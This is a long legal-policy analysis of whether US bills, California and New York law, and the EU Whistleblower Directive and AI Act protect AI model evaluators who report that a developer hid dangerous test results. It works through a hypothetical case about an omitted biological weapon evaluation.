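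An "AI violation" can be a breach of any federal law, if the breach is related to the development, deployment or use of AI. That includes older laws that don't mention AI, such as those against securities fraud. Here too the bill does not specify who must have committed the violation. This makes it better for an evaluator's employee than New York's section 740, which protects reports about the activities of a person's own employer.

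The bill's definition of an AI violation also includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the failure occurred. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

Federal courts have already interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which comes from the law on government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), which concerned a police chief who had warned that her force was too small to protect the public, the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Sayidali and colleagues are right that this test does not require a catastrophe, but someone who reports a new AI risk could still find it difficult to meet, because there may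 be no good estimate of how likely the harm is.

The AWPA protects people who report a *failure to respond* to a danger, which is a little narrower than Sayidali and colleagues' description of it as protecting people who disclose a danger. An engineer who calls a regulator the day after finding a serious flaw may not be covered, because no one has had time to respond to it. People therefore have a reason to raise the problem internally first and wait for an answer, which is often reasonable but could be a mistake if the model is due for release that week. Protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does, would be simpler.

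The wording could also cause a problem for evaluators who report concealment. A developer might respond well to a danger by strengthening the model's safeguards, then hide that the danger had existed. To be protected, a person who reported this would have to show that the concealment was itself part of a failure to respond, or that it broke a federal law.

The bill covers only violations of federal law, so if she reported only that a developer had broken California's SB 53, she would not be reporting an AI violation under the bill. This omission matters more now than it did when Grassley introduced the bill, because California and New York have since enacted frontier AI laws with some of the most specific rules about what developers must tell the public.

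### Where to report

A person could report to the US Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not limit the agencies to federal ones, so California's Attorney General would probably count. A report made only to CAISI, the federal body with the most relevant expertise, might not be protected, because CAISI tests models and develops voluntary standards but doesn't regulate developers. Someone who wanted CAISI to know would be safer telling a member of Congress and asking them to pass the information on.

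The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers the range of channels important because employees may come across risks during a model's development, testing or use. The channels do not include journalists or the public.

The bill protects internal reports only when a person makes them to people at her own employer. She can tell someone with supervisory authority over her, or a colleague whom she reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct or do something about it. For an evaluator's employee, those people work for the evaluator. The bill therefore doesn't protect a report to the developer's head of safety, who may be the only person able to fix the problem quickly.

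The AWPA also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation. It does not expressly protect a colleague who helps someone prepare a report before any investigation begins, or an employee who refuses an order to break the law. AIWI proposes adding both protections. A researcher at an evaluation organization might need the protection for refusing orders if her managers told her to sign a review she believed was unlawfully misleading.

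### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows most of the procedure from section 42121(b) of title 49, part of a federal law that protects aviation workers. As under SB 53, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment.

Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether the complaint has merit. If it finds merit, it can order the employer to take her back while the case continues. She can go to a federal district court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can then ask for a jury.

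Before suing under the AWPA, a whistleblower must complain to the Labor Department within 90 days of the retaliation. This deadline comes from the aviation procedure and is not stated in the AWPA itself, so someone who read only the bill might think they had years. For the lawsuit, the AWPA sets limits of six years after the retaliation and three years after the person knew, or should have known, the important facts, and it bars any lawsuit after ten years. It is not clear whether the earlier or the later of the first two dates applies, although the ten-year limit would be pointless if it were the earlier.

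Evaluators' staff may face another risk, because the Labor Department must notify "each person named in the complaint, including the employer". A complaint from an evaluator's employee would have to explain what she reported, and so would probably name the developer. Read literally, the provision would then require the department to notify the developer too, though Congress most likely meant the people accused of retaliation.

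If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. Someone who earned $150,000 a year and was out of work for two years could receive $600,000 in back pay alone. No contract can waive these rights, and the employer can't force her into arbitration. A companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has the same enforcement procedure.

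These remedies could deter an evaluator from dismissing someone, even under pressure from a developer. They would also make the evaluator pay for a punishment that the developer wanted. The bill includes no fine for either organization. AIWI would add civil penalties, including up to $10,000 per violation for individuals, because under the current text companies pay only the compensation that a whistleblower wins.

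### The test case under the AWPA

The employee of the nonprofit evaluator has already told her supervisor about the biological weapon test that the developer left out of its safety summary. The AWPA would protect her for telling the supervisor. It would not protect the supervisor for raising the problem with the developer, because the developer is not the supervisor's employer. If the evaluator's directors punished the supervisor for endangering the relationship with the developer, the supervisor would need protection from another law.

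The employee could go to California's Attorney General or to Congress, but she would have to describe the problem carefully. The most obvious complaint, that the summary broke SB 53, does not concern federal law, so she would do better to report that the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and that the developer had failed to respond appropriately. This would be a strong claim if the developer had released the model with the same safeguards. If it had strengthened the safeguards first, she could instead argue that the summary was a deceptive business practice, which the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits. She would not have to prove either claim, as long as her belief was reasonable.

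The AWPA would then protect her from the evaluator but apparently not from the developer. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees from their employers when they report suspected violations of the law. The federal bill would also protect reports of dangers that break no law, and it would apply in states with weaker laws than California's.

The self-employed tester would gain the most. The developer pays her, so under the bill it is her employer and could not end her contract because she reported a problem. She could also safely tell the developer's own safety team, if that team had the authority to deal with the problem, because for her that would be an internal report. This is a large improvement on California law, under which she first has to persuade a court that she is really an employee.

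Her remedies might still be disappointing, because reinstatement and back pay suit someone with a permanent job better than someone who had finished a two-week contract. If the developer never hired her again, she could argue that it had blacklisted her, but she might struggle to show how much work she had lost. People who test models for bounties are in a weaker position still. A person who won a bounty could say that the developer had paid her for work, but someone who found something alarming that did not qualify would have no payment to point to.

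The unpaid academic has no protection from the developer, which could close her account the day after her report. She could argue that free access is a form of compensation, since the bill refers to "any compensation" and access to a frontier model can be worth a lot of money. But the access must be in exchange for work she does for the developer, and she is testing the model for her own research. Her argument would be stronger if the developer had given her access on condition that she hand over her results. If a private university employs her, the bill would stop the university from punishing her.

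The Whistleblower Protection Act covers CAISI's staff because they are federal employees. The AWPA does not list government agencies among the employers it would bind.

### The amendment to the defense bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to attach the same protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so senators often use it for proposals that might not otherwise get a vote. The amendment appears to be number 6115, which the Congressional Record (2026) lists under the two senators' names on June 24, among more than 500 submitted that day.

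Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to the AWPA and say it extends protection to contractors as well as employees. But the AWPA as introduced already covers independent contractors. The amendment would do more for evaluators' staff if it protected the employees of contracting firms, since some evaluators are such firms. That seems unlikely, because the same article criticizes all the current bills for leaving out people the company does not pay. The evaluator's employee in the test case would therefore probably be no better protected under the amendment than under the AWPA.

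### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

The House draft would protect fewer kinds of reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in early June. Its narrower wording is surprising because Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the AWPA.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, section 113 would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". The remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay, resemble the AWPA's. The summary does not mention protection for reporting a danger when nobody has broken the law, which the AWPA's supporters consider that bill's most important feature.

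The summary also describes the ban as applying to "AI companies", and a nonprofit that tests other organizations' models might not be one. If the section follows the summary closely, the evaluator's employee could lose even the protection against her own employer that the AWPA would give her. The self-employed tester would still be protected against the developer.

However, the same draft would create more federal requirements whose violation a whistleblower could report. According to the summary, developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including risk assessments. Leaving out the biological weapon test might breach that duty, although the developer could answer that the draft allows redactions for public safety. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days.

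The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines such an incident to include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", whether or not anyone was hurt. If a model helped a tester with a biological weapon while its safeguards were on, that could meet the definition, at least if tests count, though it would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. A developer that withheld the result from CAISI could therefore be breaking federal law, and a tester could report the violation with protection.

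The draft would impose these duties only on developers that meet SB 53's computing threshold and have at least $50 million in annual revenue. A person who reported a danger from a smaller model might have no violation to cite, but the AWPA would cover her.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those affected. Developers' safety staff in California could then lose SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger and be left with a federal section that covers only reports of violations. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, a complaint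 that looks justified on whistleblowing alone.

Evaluators' staff would lose less, since SB 53 probably doesn't protect them. The draft would leave general state laws in place, including section 1102.5, which covers suspected violations of federal as well as state law. That section would still protect an evaluator's employee in California from retaliation by her employer if she reported a breach of the new federal rules.

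### Where the proposals stand

Neither version of the AWPA has made progress. Bill Sponsor's *A bill to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers reporting AI security*, updated in May 2026, shows no Senate action since the bill was sent to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The American Institute of Physics' policy news page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists one Republican and six Democratic cosponsors for the House version, and no action after its introduction.

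The amendment had a better chance because the defense bill was already moving through Congress. The responsible committee had sent the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate on June 15. But the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", so it has no effect unless a senator calls it up and the Senate adopts it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described a vote as a possibility. Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle the final defense bill near the end of the year, and they can include provisions that never had a separate vote.

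The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released it in June as a discussion draft without a bill number. McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but warned that legislation might not come quickly.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires, along with the amendments submitted to it. Supporters of the AWPA would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it would get a new number and start again in committee. They could change the definition of a covered individual when they reintroduce it. Obernolte and Trahan could also introduce their draft then, with or without the narrow wording of section 113.

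## The view that any working connection is enough: the EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, whoever employs them and whether or not anyone pays them. By contrast, protection under SB 53 depends on a person's job at the developer, and protection under the AWPA would depend on being paid. The Directive required EU member states to write its protections into their national laws by December 2021.

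Since August 2, 2026, the Directive has also covered reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. On paper, it now gives an evaluator's employee in the EU better protection than any of the American laws and bills would, and some of that protection binds the developer. An employee doing the same job in California has almost none of these protections.

### Why the contract should not decide

The recitals to *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, the numbered paragraphs before its articles, give the reasons for this approach. On this view, people need protection because of their "economic vulnerability" toward whoever they depend on in practice for work. A supplier can lose a customer, a freelancer a contract, and a volunteer a good reference. The Directive leaves out bystanders and ordinary complainants because they face no such pressure.

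The EU also wanted information from outsiders who work with a company, because its legislators thought they are sometimes well placed to notice a breach. A supplier, for example, may see how a manufacturer makes an unsafe product. The directive's recitals therefore ask member states to consider all the circumstances of a working relationship, not only its legal form.

This reasoning applies well to evaluators, since even a nonprofit that refuses a developer's money depends on access to the developer's models. The nonprofit's employee depends on the developer less directly, but the Directive's recitals count action against her organization, such as denial of services, blacklisting or a business boycott, as indirect retaliation.

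Giving outsiders legal rights against a developer could lead a cautious company to let in fewer of them. The Directive covers contractors but reduces the risk to companies by restricting what they can report and to whom. It protects only reports about breaches of the law. It also forbids authorities to use trade secrets for anything beyond following up a report, and requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53, apparently because of a similar worry.

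### Who may report, and what

Article 4 of the Directive applies to people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach "in a work-related context". At a minimum, this includes:

- workers, including civil servants;
- self-employed people;
- shareholders and members of a company's management;
- volunteers and trainees, paid or unpaid;
- anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier.

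It also includes people whose work has ended, and people who learned of the breach while applying for a job or negotiating a contract.

The last item on the list covers a tester at a consulting firm that a developer hires. The AWPA would protect that tester only from the firm. An evaluation organization that works for free might not count as a contractor or supplier, but its employees are still covered as workers.

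Article 5 lets the people listed in Article 4 report a breach in "another organisation" they are or were in contact with through their work. For evaluators, this phrase matters as much as the list itself, and New York's section 740 has no equivalent.

Article 4 also protects people who help the whistleblower in confidence, colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and any organization that the whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. When an evaluator's employee makes a report, the Directive can therefore protect the evaluator itself from retaliation. None of the American laws and bills discussed so far does this.

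The Directive is less generous about what people can report. The conduct must be unlawful, or defeat the purpose of the rules, in an area of EU law that the Directive covers, such as product safety, public health or network security. The Directive does not protect a person who reports a serious danger that breaks no EU rule, whereas New York's law and the AWPA can cover such reports.

Within those limits, the definition is broad. It covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. Including future breaches helps evaluators, who often test a model before its release. The definition also avoids the AWPA's difficulty with reports of concealment.

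To be protected under Article 6, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the Directive covered it. She is still protected if she makes an honest mistake. According to the recitals, her motive is irrelevant, so a developer would gain nothing by proving that she disliked the company.

### Where to report

The Directive requires every private organization with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. Whoever runs it must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. A small evaluator may fall below the threshold, but a member state can require smaller organizations to set up a channel if their activities are risky enough.

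An employee of an evaluator without a channel loses little by this, because Article 10 lets her report directly to an authority whether or not a channel exists. It is less clear whether telling her supervisor would count as an internal report. The Directive defines internal reporting as any communication of the information within an organization, but it protects internal reports only if they follow Article 7, which refers to formal channels and procedures. If her employer has no formal channel, she would be safer if she also reported to an authority after telling her supervisor.

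A developer must open its own reporting channel to its workers, but it can choose whether to open it to self-employed people and contractors' staff who deal with the developer. Whether an evaluator's employee can use the channel to warn the developer's safety team therefore depends on the developer's policy.

National authorities must acknowledge an external report within seven days unless the whistleblower asks them not to or doing so might reveal their identity. They must follow up and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. People who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

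Article 15 sometimes protects people who go public, which SB 53 and the AWPA do not expressly do. A person can go public if she has told an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit. She can also do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest";
- reporting to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation;
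- an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

Three months is a long wait when a developer may release a new model in the meantime. The exception for imminent danger would help someone who knew that a released model was giving people useful advice on biological weapons, but it would be harder to apply to a model still in testing. Someone could not rely on Article 15 merely because they disagreed with an authority's decision. According to the recitals, an authority can respond appropriately by closing a case because the breach was clearly minor.

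### Retaliation and the burden of proof

Article 19 of the Directive prohibits "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, intimidation, reputational damage, loss of business, industry-wide blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services. Many of these are things a customer or business partner would do, and the article does not limit the ban to employers. The recitals confirm that the ban extends to customers, recipients of services and people in other organizations that the whistleblower deals with through work. A developer that pressed an evaluator to dismiss someone would therefore have a much weaker defense in the EU than under the AWPA.

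If she goes to court, she has to establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever caused it has to prove that there were good grounds for it. Unlike an employee suing under SB 53, she doesn't need evidence that her report contributed to the detriment before the burden of proof shifts.

This presumption may not help the evaluator itself. It refers to a detriment "suffered by the reporting person", but if the developer ended the evaluator's access, most of the harm would fall on the organization. The evaluator could argue that Article 4 extends the whole chapter on retaliation to connected organizations "where relevant". Both readings are plausible.

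Member states must ensure that whistleblowers can get full compensation, and temporary relief while their case is pending. They must also penalize anyone who retaliates, obstructs a report or brings a vexatious lawsuit against a whistleblower, but the Directive lets each state set the size of the penalties. No agreement can waive these rights, and the Directive also restricts the use of confidentiality agreements and trade secret claims against whistleblowers.

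### What changed on August 2, 2026

An annex to the Directive lists the EU laws whose breaches people can report, and the EU can amend it to add more. For the AI Act, the EU instead put the provision in the Act itself. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

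Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) explains that before August 2, the Commission's position was that the Directive would not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. It did protect them if the conduct they reported also broke rules already within its scope, such as those on product safety or privacy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start because the Act was a product safety law. That argument could still matter to someone whose employer punished her for a report made before that date.

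On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and require a developer to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a recent law that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, did not delay these powers.

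Article 87 is useful to evaluators because the Act regulates the things they test. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents and loss of control. They must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Failing to meet any of these duties is a breach that someone could report.

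Some of an evaluator's findings would still fall outside the Act. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2, 2025, so an alarming result about an older model may not yet be evidence of a breach. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for a website about the AI Act, also consider it unclear whether the protection extends to risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. If it does not, that is a serious gap for evaluators, because METR's reviews of Anthropic were largely about the company's internal use of its models.

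A report also depends on someone having time to read it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office then sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so a whistleblower's report will probably not lead to a quick fine.

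### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission says it is for people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models or of other AI systems that the office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's examples, which include current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's management.

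An evaluator's employee is not obviously on that list, but the European Commission's statement of August 2026 refers more loosely to "people working with" providers, which describes her fairly well. AIWI also reads the rules as open to anyone who gained the information in a professional context. She can probably use the tool, though it would help if the Commission named evaluators.

She can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask her questions without learning who she is. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

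AIWI adds that three staff members receive all reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share her identity with anyone else. It thinks well of these arrangements but could not check how they work in practice. It discloses that it advised the office on the tool's policies.

Anonymity may protect an evaluator's employee less than someone at a large company. If only four people outside the developer saw a test result, the developer could guess who reported it as soon as the AI Office asked about it. An investigator could reduce this risk by asking for the whole series of tests.

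An evaluation organization can't use the whistleblower tool, which is for individuals. The AI Office also has a complaints tool, which is open to organizations and requires no professional connection, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. But the complaint must concern an AI system that the office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. Complaints are also not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a third channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, but few evaluators do that. An evaluator worried about an unreleased model has no channel designed for that concern.

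The Commission does not appear to have published figures on use of the whistleblower tool, and there seem to be no reported cases since August about retaliation for an AI Act report. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, but this duty does not cover reports made directly to the AI Office.

### The test case in an EU country

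Suppose the nonprofit evaluator is in Berlin and the employee who found the omitted biological weapon test has a German contract. The developer is American and offers its newest model in the EU.

She could go to the AI Office or a German authority, but her best complaint would differ from the one in California, which was that the published safety summary was misleading. The AI Act's duties on dangerous capabilities mostly cover what a developer does and what it tells regulators, so an incomplete public summary is weaker evidence of a breach. She would do better to report that the developer had failed to assess or reduce a serious biological risk. If she had reason to suspect that the developer had also omitted the result from its answers to the AI Office, she could report that too, since inaccurate answers can lead to a fine.

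The evaluator could not lawfully dismiss her for the report, nor could the developer lawfully demand her dismissal or try to have her blacklisted. If the developer ended the evaluator's access because of her report, that would be indirect retaliation according to the recitals, though getting a court to restore the access would be harder.

Suing the developer would also be harder, because it would raise two questions that her claim against the evaluator does not. The access agreement might specify Californian law, and a German court would have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over an American company and whether German whistleblower law applied to the dispute.

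A self-employed tester in Germany has a simpler claim, because Article 4 covers self-employed people and Article 19 lists the cancellation of service contracts as a form of retaliation. The unpaid academic has a far stronger claim than she would in the United States. She is a worker at her university and came into contact with the developer through her research, so the developer would probably be retaliating if it closed her account in response to a report. The developer could argue that she does not depend on it for income, but the recitals extend protection to people who do not rely on their work for income.

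A German civil servant who tested models would count as a worker. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute rely on British law because the UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive.

### How national law and security rules limit the result

The employee in Berlin would sue under Germany's whistleblower law, not the Directive itself. In *Faccini Dori v. Recreb* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a member state has implemented the Directive badly, employees there may have fewer rights than the Directive requires.

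Some have apparently done so. All the member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but the Commission found in a 2024 report that several needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote, member states had not yet added the AI Act to these laws. Article 87 of the Act may help, because the Act is a regulation and so applies without national legislation. But the article refers back to a directive, and an employer could argue that a national law with a fixed list of covered rules does not include the Act.

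Koivula and Koch expected people to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case to the EU. Their advice predates the AI Office's tool, and the Directive provides for equal protection whether people report to a national authority or an EU body. The advice is still sensible in a country whose law is unclear about reports to EU bodies, if the country has a suitable authority. In Ireland, for example, the government had not yet designated a regulator to receive disclosures about AI, though the Protected Disclosures Commissioner could take them.

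A good statute may also fail in practice. About 150 countries have some legal protection for whistleblowers, but many people who expose corruption still face retaliation, according to Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026).

Article 3 of the Directive leaves national and EU rules on classified information in place, preserves member states' power to protect their essential security interests, and excludes some reports about defense procurement. These exceptions concern governments' secrets, so a developer cannot invoke them by marking a document "confidential". But tests for biological weapons could involve material that a government has classified. The Directive would not protect an employee who revealed that material, even to show that a developer had broken the AI Act. She might have to report a missing result without describing the test.

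### The test case in California

If the evaluator is instead in California and the employee works under a Californian contract, she can still use the AI Office's tool, which accepts reports from outside the EU. If the developer offers the model in Europe, the office can investigate and fine the developer wherever the evidence came from. But being allowed to use the tool doesn't protect her from retaliation, as AIWI points out about an employee based in California.

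Protection depends on the law that governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. An American who worked for the Californian evaluator from Paris would therefore be protected, while a French citizen who worked at its Berkeley office under a Californian contract would not.

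The employee in California might still want to report to the AI Office, because it has specialist staff and can demand the missing result from the developer, but she would rely on the office to keep her identity secret. AIWI suggests that Americans may also qualify for the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower protection if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. Seeking that protection requires a separate procedure and legal advice, and an omission from a safety summary would not always mislead investors.

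Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably not fill the gap. It protects reports about violations of federal, state or local law, not breaches of the EU's AI Act. It would cover a second report to California's Attorney General, but if the evaluator then dismissed her, the evaluator could argue that it did so because of her report to the AI Office.

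## The view that access should carry protection: proposals that name evaluators

A proposal for the United States would base a person's protection on what a developer has let her see, rather than on her work, as the EU Directive does. On July 15, 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, published suggested amendments to the AWPA. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) ask Congress to protect anyone who has non-public access under a written agreement, and to make both the developer and the person's own employer liable for retaliation.

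The proposal cites two federal laws that already protect people who work for outside organizations. Those laws are good precedents for protecting an evaluator's employee from the evaluator, which the AWPA would do anyway. They are much weaker precedents for holding the developer liable, the new part of the proposal.

### The people the bill misses

Gitau and colleagues consider a researcher whose organization tests a model before release, often under an unpaid partnership. She may notice that the developer has reported results selectively, designed an evaluation to understate the model's abilities, misled a regulator, or released a model despite tests that flagged substantial risks. As they read the AWPA, she is not a "covered individual" in relation to the developer, because she neither works for it nor contracts with it.

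This is close to the test case, in which the developer left a biological weapon test out of its safety summary. But the proposal is inconsistent about the evaluator's status. It describes the partnership as "not a paid contract" and then calls the evaluation organization a contractor of the developer. If a nonprofit takes no money from developers, whether existing law protects its staff could depend on whether it counts as a contractor.

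### What each change would do in the test case

One amendment would replace "individual" with "person", a word that in federal statutes normally includes organizations. An evaluation organization could then bring a claim itself, which makes sense because it suffers most of the harm when a developer ends its access. But this change alone would help only organizations that a developer pays as independent contractors, which excludes the nonprofit in the test case.

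Gitau and colleagues take the word "person" from the False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the government. The act is a weaker model than it first appears, because it lets any person sue over such fraud but protects only employees, contractors and agents from retaliation.

The most important amendment would cover anyone an employer has given access to "a non-public AI system or related safety-relevant information" under a written agreement. The employee in the test case would qualify because she saw unpublished results under her organization's access agreement. She probably would not need to have signed it herself. Including information is useful because some evaluators' staff mostly read documents, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's risk report. A colleague who only heard about the result from her might not qualify, because the developer never gave him access to it.

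A developer could try to avoid the rule by giving access informally, but few would want to, because they would then have no written promise of confidentiality.

The unpaid academic would gain the most from this amendment. Her access agreement would be enough to protect her if it was in writing and covered something non-public. An academic who used free credits to test a model already on sale would still have no protection, and neither would researchers who probe models without an invitation. A bounty hunter who found something alarming but won no money would be covered only if the program gave her access to a non-public system under written terms.

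Covering more people would achieve little if the bill still bound only the evaluator. The proposal would therefore extend the definition of "employer" to any entity that can influence a covered person's work for the developer through a written contract, paid or unpaid. The bill would then more clearly forbid a developer from having that person dismissed or blacklisted. It would probably also count the developer's head of safety as part of that person's employer, so a warning to the head of safety would be a protected internal report. The supervisor in the test case would then have the protection he lacks under the current bill.

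The phrase "work for the developer" needs revision because it does not cover an independent evaluator's employee or an academic doing her own research. Congress could refer instead to work on the developer's models.

Two problems would remain even with better wording. The proposal adds action against a person's immigration status to the punishments the bill forbids, but it does not add loss of access, so the developer might still be free to close the academic's account. The bill's main financial remedy is double back pay, which would give the academic nothing because she would have lost no pay. She could claim compensation for other losses, such as a ruined research project, but might find them hard to value.

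A separate amendment on penalties may matter more to someone with no pay to lose. It would let the Labor Department fine an organization up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. The academic would receive none of the money, but the risk of a fine would give the developer a reason not to retaliate against her.

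The proposal would also let people who are protected because of their access go straight to a federal district court if a complaint to the Labor Department "is not appropriate" for them. The department's procedure suits disputes between employers and their staff, so an academic with no job to return to has good reason to skip it. But the proposal does not specify when the procedure is inappropriate. If she went to court and a judge decided that she should have complained to the department, the 90-day deadline for doing so might already have passed. It would be safer to let everyone choose between the department and the court.

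Two further amendments would make the test case easier to report. One would cover breaches of state AI laws, so the employee could report the omission as a violation of SB 53. The other would delete the requirement that someone failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Gitau and colleagues object to this requirement because a developer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the whistleblower had lost her protection.

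### *Lawson v. FMR*

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the better known of the two precedents. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had defrauded its shareholders with help from its accountants, Arthur Andersen. Senator Grassley, who introduced the AWPA, wrote the whistleblower provision with Senator Patrick Leahy. It forbids a public company, or any "contractor" of one, from punishing "an employee" for reporting certain kinds of fraud, but does not specify whose employee that must be.

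The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson, a senior finance director with 14 years' service, complained that the accounting overstated the cost of running the funds, which could have raised the fees investors paid. She alleged that her employer then treated her so badly that she was forced to leave. Zang, a portfolio manager, alleged that his employer fired him for raising concerns about errors in a draft statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies, known together as FMR, argued that section 806 protected only the employees of public companies.

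FMR lost six to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a law barring a contractor from discharging "an employee" ordinarily refers to the contractor's own employee. She also described what had happened to outsiders who questioned Enron. Arthur Andersen took a partner off its Enron team after Enron officials objected to the partner's questions about accounting. The brokerage UBS PaineWebber fired a broker within hours of Enron complaining that he had advised Enron employees to sell their shares. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access could face the same kind of pressure.

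Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this gave the law "a stunning reach". She said a babysitter who lost his job after warning a parent that the family's teenage son might be involved in internet fraud could bring a federal case if that parent worked at Walmart. A company that cleaned a Starbucks could be sued over a false invoice from another client. She also pointed out that the section's headings refer to employees of publicly traded companies.

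Ginsburg replied that the Labor Department had read the law her way for almost a decade. Nobody could name a contractor's employee who, in that time, had brought a claim unrelated to shareholder fraud. She mentioned possible limits, such as excluding brief business dealings or reports unconnected with the contractor's work for the public company, but left them for later cases. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but objected that the second limit had no basis in the statute's text.

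Gitau and colleagues consider the problem in *Lawson* directly analogous to the one evaluators face. They also cite an earlier dispute over section 806, in which Leahy and Grassley complained that narrow readings of the law had led the Labor Department to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. This history supports Gitau and colleagues' view that legislators should define coverage broadly from the start.

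But Lawson and Zang were suing their own employers. Ginsburg's reasoning depended on that, because she argued that contractors control their own staff and only an employer can give someone her job back. An equivalent rule for AI would protect an evaluator's employee only from retaliation by the evaluator.

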